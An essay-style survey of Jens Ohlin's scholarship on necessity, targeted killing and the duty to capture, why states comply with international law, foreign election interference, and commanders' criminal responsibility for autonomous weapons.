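Ohlin returned to necessity, one of the conditions of self-defence, in *Necessity in International Law* (2016), written with the philosopher Larry May. Ohlin and May argue that lawyers confuse several meanings of the term. In the decision to go to war, necessity is mainly a limit, because a state may fight in self-defence only if it has to. Governments also plead necessity to excuse breaking a rule in an emergency.

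Once a war has begun, necessity is mostly a licence. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers whenever doing so helps win the war, unless a specific rule forbids it, such as the bans on torture and on attacking civilians. Ohlin and May traced this meaning to the Lieber Code of 1863 and argued that it has hardly changed since. States have instead made war more humane by adding prohibitions. Shue (2018), in *Review of Jens David Ohlin and Larry May, Necessity in International Law*, found this account convincing but could not see how a licence to kill could be "grounded in the principle of humane treatment", as the book also claims.

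Suppose American forces find a man who plans bombings for an armed group. He is asleep in an isolated house, where soldiers could arrest him at little risk or a drone could kill him. Human rights law, which governs police work, requires the forces to try to capture him first. But as Ohlin reads the laws of war, the forces may kill him, just as they could bomb a barracks at night.

In *The Duty to Capture* (2013), Ohlin argued that no single concept of necessity can reconcile the different answers to whether a state must try to capture someone. The answer depends on the state's relationship to that person. A state must try to capture people over whom it acts as sovereign, but not members of an organisation it is fighting as a belligerent. American citizenship would not settle the matter, because a citizen can also belong to such an organisation.

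*Targeted Killings* (2012), the volume that grew out of the Pennsylvania conference, asked whether a state may kill suspected terrorists without trial, and under which law. Its eighteen essays reached no agreed answer. Fernando Tesón thought such killing was particularly justified against terrorists because they set out to kill civilians, while Jeremy Waldron warned that a state's enemies could use the same reasoning against it.

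In his chapter *Targeting Co-Belligerents*, Ohlin (2011) addressed the narrower question of who may be a target. One person rarely threatens a country alone, so the state must link him to a group that does. Ohlin argued that borrowing this link from criminal law would protect suspects less, although its strict tests of complicity and conspiracy might appeal to people who worry about civil liberties. Complicity covers many people who help only indirectly, which is tolerable because defendants can dispute the evidence in court, but the target of a drone strike has no chance to do so beforehand.

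Ohlin preferred membership, the test that armies already use. The enemy can identify soldiers by their uniforms, and the soldiers know that they are targets. For groups without uniforms, he proposed "functional membership", which depends on a person's role and especially on whether he receives and carries out the group's orders. The bomb planner would count as a member, but a shopkeeper who once gave the group money probably would not.

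This is a sensible way to narrow the list of targets, but it loses much of what made membership attractive. Ohlin admitted that the functional test is far less public than a uniform. Somebody has to infer the man's role from intelligence, which may be wrong. Martin, in *Comment on Jens Ohlin's "Targeting Co-Belligerents"*, thought the proposal sounded reasonable but wondered whether it left important questions open. Ohlin (2012), in *Targeted Killings Symposium*, accepted that the test applies only if the United States is at war with al-Qaeda, the point Martin had questioned.

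Governments don't always want to limit their targets to members of armed groups. Just Security quotes an Israeli army spokesperson as saying that Israel acts against everyone who took part in the massacre of 7 October 2023, "regardless of their membership in a terrorist organization". Under Ohlin's test, a man who took part that day and then went home would probably not be a lawful target a month later.

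Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, thought the sleeping bomb planner had more protection than Ohlin allowed. He relied on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, which bans methods of war that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Goodman argued that this ban covers killing someone when capturing them would be just as feasible. The treaty also protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party", which he tentatively read to include a defenceless fighter at the attacker's mercy.

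Ohlin responded that a list of specific prohibitions does not add up to a general duty to use the least force, as summarised in Opinio Juris' *Jens Ohlin Posts Response to Ryan Goodman Paper on Capture Over Kill* (2013). In *The Capture-or-Kill Debate #11*, Goodman (2013) replied that he had never claimed it did, and showed that Ohlin had answered an argument about wounded soldiers when Goodman's was about defenceless ones. Goodman was right on both points, but they still disagreed about whether "superfluous injury" includes death. Goodman cited Red Cross commentaries according to which the object of combat is to disarm the enemy. Ohlin replied that even if most of the experts who helped negotiate the treaty had favoured such a rule, this would not prove that the treaty contained it.

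Other scholars are divided. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013), in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, sided with Ohlin. Greenawalt (2018), in *Targeted Capture*, argued that the duty to capture is part of military necessity itself. Chehtman questions the idea of a licence to kill. He thinks the laws of war only give soldiers immunity from prosecution and cannot by themselves make a killing permissible, since human rights law also applies in war.

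Ohlin and May also argued that a duty to capture would be impractical because soldiers would have to judge how dangerous each opponent is, a judgment "that even juries struggle with". This argument is persuasive for a firefight but much less so for a targeted killing, where the attackers may have watched one man for weeks and have time to compare a raid with a missile. To reduce needless deaths, Ohlin and May instead suggested tighter limits on civilian harm and on weapons such as cluster munitions. *The Duty to Capture* (Ohlin and May, 2016), a chapter of the book, adds that a state might have to stop attacking altogether once its enemy is too weak to be a threat. Ohlin continued to work on these questions as an editor of *Weighing Lives in War* (2017), a collection on necessity, proportionality and the distinction between soldiers and civilians.

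### Why a state should comply

These arguments matter little if governments obey international law only when it suits them. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner came close to saying so in *The Limits of International Law* (2005), arguing that states pursue their own interests and that the law does not lead them to comply when doing so would go against those interests. Ohlin answered them in *The Assault on International Law* (2015). In a review of the same title, Howse called Ohlin's opponents the New Realists, for whom law is merely a language states use to justify outcomes already determined by power.

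Their argument is easiest to follow in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, have signed a treaty limiting the troops on their border. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first.

| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by breaching. If B breaches, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by breaching. A does better by breaching in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both breach and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had complied.

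Repetition can make compliance the better choice for a state. Suppose that each state complies until the other breaches, and then never complies again. By breaching, A gains 2 in the current round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later one (1 instead of 3). How much the later losses matter depends on *d*, the present value to A of one unit of payoff in the next round. Permanent compliance is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and breach is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so compliance is at least as good when *d* is ½ or more. At *d* = 0.8, compliance is worth 15 and breach 9. A government that expects to lose office soon might have a *d* of 0.25, and then compliance is worth 4 and breach about 5.3. Compliance also fails if both states know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to comply in that round, so breaching in the round before brings no later loss, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier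 round.

Goldsmith and Posner could accept all of this. On their view, a state that complies to benefit in later rounds is following its interests, and the treaty gives it no further reason to comply. They were also sceptical that treaties could solve genuine collective problems among many states.

In *The Assault on International Law*, Ohlin disputes their idea of rationality. He holds that rational agents follow through on their plans even when they have a chance to defect. One problem he discusses is the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. He pays in the morning, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain by drinking. If you know you will reconsider then, you cannot sincerely intend at midnight to drink it, and you get nothing. Someone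 who sticks to worthwhile plans can form that intention, so they get the million dollars and a day of illness.

A government that reconsiders its treaties at every opportunity has the same problem. It cannot sincerely assure its neighbour that it will comply, and a neighbour that knows this will not comply either, so both get a payoff of 1. A government that keeps to its plans can get 3. It could still get 5 by breaching after the other side has complied, but on Ohlin's account it has a reason not to, because the plan to cooperate was a good one and the other side is doing its part. This reason does not depend on retaliation, so it could hold even in the last round.

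Goldsmith and Posner do not appear to have answered Ohlin in print. They could reply that a state does best by seeming committed, benefiting from other states' trust and then breaching. Ohlin's theory works well if states can tell whether each other's assurances are sincere, but governments' intentions are often hard to read, and a new government may not feel bound by the last one's plans. Even a sincere government could ask why it should forgo a payoff of 5 once its neighbour has complied. Philosophers have disputed that question for decades, and many think the rational choice in the toxin puzzle is not to drink the toxin.

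Howse called Ohlin an accomplished scholar of the law of war and described the book as an attempt to expose the "shaky social scientific and philosophical foundations" of New Realism. Ralph Janik, in the *Austrian Review of International and European Law*, thought it read like a thriller, at least for people fond of international law. The publisher uses that line in its advertising, though it is praise for the writing more than the theory.

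### Russia and the 2016 election

During the 2016 presidential campaign, Russian agents hacked and leaked Democratic Party emails and posed as Americans on social media. Colleagues often asked Ohlin whether this was illegal, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Palmer Prize Winner's Book Explores How to Legally Define Foreign Interference*. In *Election Interference* (2020), he argued that it was, because it violated the right of self-determination, a people's right to decide its own future. He rejected the reasons others had given, that it was an act of cyberwar or an attack on American sovereignty. The book won Chicago-Kent's civil liberties prize in 2021.

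Other legal categories fit Russia's election interference poorly. A fake Facebook post is not an armed attack. To find a violation of sovereignty, lawyers usually look for damage on a state's territory or a foreign power taking over some function of its government. The ban on intervention requires coercion, and an American who reads Russian propaganda can still vote as he likes. Self-determination comes closer to describing the wrong, because an election is a decision that a people makes together, and the Russians secretly took part in another people's decision.

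Ohlin proposed that countries ban outsiders from participating in their elections, make social media more transparent, and punish citizens who solicit foreign interference. Prosecutors can reach those citizens more easily than agents in Russia. The ban is harder to defend because, if broad, it might silence a Canadian columnist who openly criticises an American candidate. Transparency seems a better remedy when the problem is foreigners pretending to be locals.

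Clarke (2021), in *Book Review*, called the book "a valuable correction to the debate" but noted that international lawyers still had no consensus on the issue. Ohlin also co-edited collections of other scholars' work on cyberwar (2015) and foreign interference (*Defending Democracies*, 2021).

This argument is likely to face an objection also made to *Defending Humanity*, which relied on self-determination too. White and Binder pointed out that lawyers generally recognise a people's right to break away only in colonial cases. Binder added that, for the population of an existing state, self-determination ordinarily means majority rule through elections. That reading weakened the book's argument for defending nations inside states, but it supports Ohlin's argument here.

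*Election Interference* (2020) addresses other objections, including that states have not complained of interference in these terms and that the right may not bind a state acting outside its own territory. A more difficult objection is that so many states, including the United States, have interfered in foreign elections that international law can hardly forbid it. Frequent violations don't abolish a rule, and governments usually conceal such operations, which may mean they know they are doing wrong. But they also conceal ordinary spying, which most lawyers don't think international law forbids.

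## Autonomous weapons and the responsibility of commanders

In the cases so far, a person chose whom to attack, but an autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have long used such weapons for defence. The Phalanx gun, for example, shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, writes that by 2023 armed forces had also used weapons with a fully autonomous mode for attacks in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. He notes that people normally supervise the drones in Ukraine, so it is unclear whether any of them has attacked entirely on its own.

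When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, it isn't obvious who has committed a crime. In *The Combatant's Stance* (2016), an article in *International Law Studies*, Ohlin argued that soldiers will have to treat sophisticated autonomous weapons as if they had minds. He argued that this does not excuse the people who use them, and that a commander can be guilty of the war crimes such a weapon carries out. He conceded that many prosecutions would have to rest on the commander's recklessness, which international criminal law handles badly.

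### Treating a machine as an opponent

Suppose a soldier is hiding behind a wall from an armed robot, which has started to circle round to her left. She knows nothing about its software, but she can predict its next move quite well by assuming that it wants to kill her, believes she is behind the wall and is looking for a clear shot. Ohlin calls this the combatant's stance. The name echoes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". In Dennett's example, someone playing against a chess computer does best to assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are.

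Ohlin argues that a soldier has no real alternative to treating the machine as a rational opponent, because she cannot make sense of its strategic behaviour in any other way. She does not need to treat a landmine like this, since it just explodes when someone steps on it. The approach works only to the extent that the machine resembles a rational opponent. Image-recognition software sometimes makes mistakes that no human would make, and a soldier who assumes that the robot sees what she sees will not predict them.

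Heller objects to saying that machines decide whom to kill. He argues that they carry out targeting rules that people programmed into them, even when nobody foresaw the result. This need not contradict Ohlin, whose premise is about what the soldier has to assume, not what happens inside the robot.

Ohlin then argues that the soldier's assumption doesn't settle whether the robot is a moral agent, something that can deserve blame. A chess player can assume the computer has a plan without thinking it guilty of anything. *AI and the Future of IR* goes further and concludes that machines currently lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires. Ohlin doesn't need to take a side, because he thinks the commander could be guilty either way.

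If the machine is not an agent, it is a weapon, and a commander who uses it to kill civilians is in the same position as one who uses artillery. The laws of war already apply to the commander rather than the equipment. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes the rule of distinction, which requires that combatants "not make civilians the object of attack". If the machine is an agent, the commander has committed the crime through another agent. The Rome Statute covers this too, since a person can commit a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". A machine might be a rational agent without being a "person" under the statute, and Ohlin's early work on the several meanings of that word would lead one to expect this gap. A court could then treat the machine as a weapon.

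The machine's status matters more for command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty even if he didn't know about those crimes but should have. Heller reports that nearly all scholars think the doctrine doesn't apply to machine subordinates, although a few believe that a machine can have a guilty state of mind. If those few were right, prosecutors would find it easier to convict a careless commander. So the question Ohlin set aside could affect some verdicts, though not his own argument, which treats the commander as a perpetrator rather than a negligent supervisor.

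### The camp as a machine

Ohlin found the basis for this liability in the Nuremberg trials and later tribunals. The Nuremberg judges wrote in 1946 that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". But many defendants of that period had worked inside what people described as a machine, such as a concentration camp, and said they had been only cogs in it. At the Dachau trial of 1945, an American military court convicted all forty defendants of taking part in a common plan to mistreat prisoners, without having to connect each defendant to particular deaths. The ICTY later drew on the camp trials for the systemic form of joint criminal enterprise.

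Ohlin argues that courts have known for decades how to convict people who let a killing system operate. An autonomous weapon is such a system in the form of a literal machine. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly presents artificial intelligence as extending a trend, from long-range artillery through strategic bombing, that puts ever more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it.

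The comparison is convincing for a commander who wants the crime to happen. His guilt is, if anything, plainer than a camp commandant's, because no guard's choice comes between his order and the deaths. A guard can also refuse. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons turn out to follow the rules of combat better than people do.

The concentration camp trials offer little guidance on a commander's guilt when an autonomous weapon goes wrong. A camp had a criminal purpose, and the people who ran it knew that, whereas most commanders will presumably launch an autonomous weapon for a lawful purpose. Ohlin's theory of joint intentions doesn't help either, since a commander and a drone do not share a plan as two gang members do.

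### Intent, near-certainty and risk

Suppose a colonel sends an autonomous drone to patrol a road behind enemy lines and destroy army trucks. It attacks a civilian bus and kills thirty passengers. In one version, the colonel has programmed it to attack buses because he wants to terrorise the population. In another, he wants to destroy only trucks, but his engineers have shown him that the drone cannot tell a truck from a bus, and he knows that buses use the road all day. In a third, the drone attacks a bus by mistake on about one patrol in twenty. The colonel knows this and could wait until the buses stop running at night, but he launches it anyway.

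| The colonel's state of mind | ICC's rules on intent | ICTY's case law |
|---|---|---|
| He wants to kill civilians | Punishable | Punishable |
| He is practically certain that the drone will attack a bus | Punishable | Punishable |
| He knows there is a risk and takes it | Not punishable under the general rule | Punishable under a test that the judges stated but did not need to apply |

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The second condition covers the colonel who is practically certain. In the example, the drone attacks the bus itself. If it had attacked an army truck and the explosion had killed people on a bus beside it, this condition would not make him guilty, because those deaths would be collateral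 damage, which can be lawful even when the attacker foresees it.

The colonel who merely takes a risk would probably escape conviction at the ICC. Cox (2021) explains how this came about in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*. An early draft of the Rome Statute defined recklessness, but the delegates dropped the definition because none of the crimes they had agreed on used it. One delegate, Roger Clark, recalled that recklessness and its European counterpart "suffered banishment by consensus". In 2007, a panel of ICC judges in Thomas Lubanga's case interpreted Article 30 as including a version of recklessness. Later panels rejected that reading, and the appeal judges wrote in 2014 that it would have been better not to mention "risk" at all.

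The ICTY's position is less clear. Its leading case on attacks against civilians concerned Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled Sarajevo and shot at its residents. The trial judges held in 2003 that a reckless attack on civilians counts as "wilful" and is therefore a war crime. They took their definition of "wilful" from a Red Cross commentary, which covers an attacker who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". The appeal judges agreed. Under that definition, the colonel who took the risk is guilty.

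Cox, a former US Army lawyer who was teaching at Cornell, thinks the Galić test is a mistake that nobody checked. The Red Cross commentary borrowed its definition from a rule about people in an enemy's custody. Soldiers normally have no reason to use force on a prisoner, but in combat they may use it unless a rule forbids it. Cox supports this contrast with the different meanings of necessity that Ohlin and May describe. He also found that the tribunal never convicted anyone for a merely reckless attack. The judges concluded that Galić's attacks were "at the very least" indiscriminate, and Cox takes this to mean that Galić knew he was attacking civilians. In later cases, the judges found that the attacks were deliberate.

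He is persuasive on the cases, but a test that judges announced and upheld on appeal is still some evidence of what they thought the law was. Others have relied on that test or on similar statements. After the American attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, Human Rights Watch told the US defence secretary that people who recklessly violate the laws of war are guilty of war crimes. The US military's investigation concluded that no war crime had occurred because the attack on the hospital was unintentional.

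Ohlin had addressed this problem in *Targeting and the Concept of Intent* (2013), before he wrote about autonomous weapons. He called the word *intent* "notoriously vague", because it covers both people who want a result and people who are indifferent to a result they know is practically certain. But he opposed stretching it to cover recklessness. If it did, a commander who bombs a barracks knowing that civilians may die would have "intentionally" attacked them, and there would be no point in asking whether the harm was proportionate. He instead proposed a separate war crime of recklessly attacking civilians.

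This is a better solution than the Galić test. It also fits Ohlin's objection to the extended form of joint criminal enterprise. The colonel who took a chance with the buses would be guilty of a crime, but a court would not class him with the colonel who set out to terrorise people. The difficulty is political, because states would have to agree to the new crime, and those that negotiated the Rome Statute deliberately left recklessness out of its general rule.

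Autonomous weapons also make the line between risk and certainty less clear, because a commander can use the same software repeatedly. If the drone attacks a bus on one patrol in twenty, the chance of at least one such attack in 90 patrols is 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or about 99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that a colonel who orders all 90 is practically certain to kill civilians, but the same is true of anyone who plans a long bombing campaign, since some bomb will eventually hit the wrong building. Lawyers don't regard every such planner as a war criminal. The colonel is culpable because he could have avoided the risk by waiting for night, and a crime of recklessness would allow a court to consider that.

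### Can anyone fairly be responsible?

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that nobody can justly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. He considers the designers, the commander and the machine. He argues that designers are less responsible for a weapon's actions the more autonomous it is, and that a machine cannot be punished. If commanders were held responsible, they would sometimes be blamed for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths.

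Ohlin's argument partly answers Sparrow's objection. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground cannot control which child it bites, but he chose to let it loose. The colonel likewise chose the drone, the road and the hour. It is fair to blame him for the risk he knew about, even if he should not be blamed as though he had ordered the attack. The objection therefore counts against convicting him of intentional killing, but much less against convicting him of the separate crime that Ohlin wanted.

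But if the drone fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the colonel was not reckless, and Ohlin's argument gives no basis for blaming anyone else. Heller accepts that such cases will occur but denies that they are special. A bombardier is not a war criminal if an unexpected wind carries his bombs into a neighbourhood, and neither is a soldier who shoots a child because he honestly mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade. Heller cites a commentary on the Rome Statute in which Otto Triffterer and Ohlin make the same point about an attacker who does not realise that a building is a hospital. Heller thinks the important question is whether machines will make such errors more often than soldiers do, and he expects that they will eventually make fewer.

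That comparison is fair for soldiers' mistakes but not for their crimes. A soldier who decides to shoot men who have surrendered is guilty, but nobody is guilty when a drone attacks them because of a flaw that nobody knew about. Even if machines kill fewer people wrongly, a larger share of those deaths could have no culprit. Sparrow would still object to that, but Simpson and Müller (2016) might not, because they deny in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

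Critics also worry that so many people contribute to an autonomous weapon that each can blame the others. Heller replies that more people means more chances of finding a guilty one. He imagines a weapon that kills a group of policemen because it mistakes their uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it didn't know this could happen, but the programmer did, and Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. It's not clear whom the programmer aided, since the officer is innocent and, on Heller's own view, the weapon is not an agent. Ohlin's idea that a person can commit a crime through somebody or something else fits this case better. But the programmer knew only of a risk, so the ICC would probably have to acquit him as well.

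### *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*

Ohlin returned to the subject when he co-edited *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) with the military ethicist Jai Galliott and the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh. The publisher's description on PhilPeople presents the book as a response to a debate in which advocacy groups wanted a ban, most great powers refused to support one, and states had not agreed on a definition of the weapons. UN talks on them had begun in Geneva in 2014 but had not produced a treaty. The book's introduction is titled *An Effort to Balance the Lopsided Autonomous Weapons Debate*, and by "lopsided" the editors evidently meant tilted against the weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, had the support of more than 200 organisations by 2023.

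Not all the contributors defended the weapons. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, observes that most scholars ask whether autonomous weapons can follow the rules once fighting has begun. He asks instead whether a machine that starts hostilities without human oversight could satisfy the rules on going to war.

Ohlin's chapter *Autonomous Weapons and Reactive Attitudes* takes the term "reactive attitudes" from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who used it for feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people have towards those who treat them badly or well. A soldier whose friend has died in a robot's attack may hate the robot as she would hate a sniper. Her hatred goes beyond the combatant's stance, because she can predict what the robot will do without resenting it. People who blame the machine may then ask fewer questions about who launched it. *AI and the Future of IR*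 describes a similar danger, that confusing different kinds of agency will erode responsibility. But the soldier's hatred of the robot is no defence for the commander, whose guilt depends on what he knew and wanted when he launched it.
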